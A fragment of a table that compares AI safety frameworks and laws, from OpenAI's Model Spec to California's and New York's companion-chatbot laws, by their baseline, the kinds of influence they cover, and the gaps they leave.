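| OpenAI's Model Spec | None for most rules | All four, with most detail on facts, encouragement and relationship | Gaps between the rules and the model's behaviour |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | The tools of about 2021, with possible adjustments for competitors | Mainly facts and technical ability | Persuasion, and deaths scattered among many users |
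| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Harm expected without the model | Facts, plus encouragement and framing on a large scale | Unintended harm to individuals |
| EU Code of Practice | For some testing, a model of similar safety | Facts, plus encouragement and framing on a large scale | Isolated users whom nobody has targeted |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | The decision the person would otherwise have made | Encouragement, relationship and framing, if manipulative or exploitative | Agreement that is harmful but not clearly manipulative |
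| California's companion law | None | Facts and encouragement about self-harm, and a little of the relationship | Flattery, and dependence among adults |
| New York's companion law | None | A little of the relationship, and the response to a crisis | Harmful replies before or after a referral |
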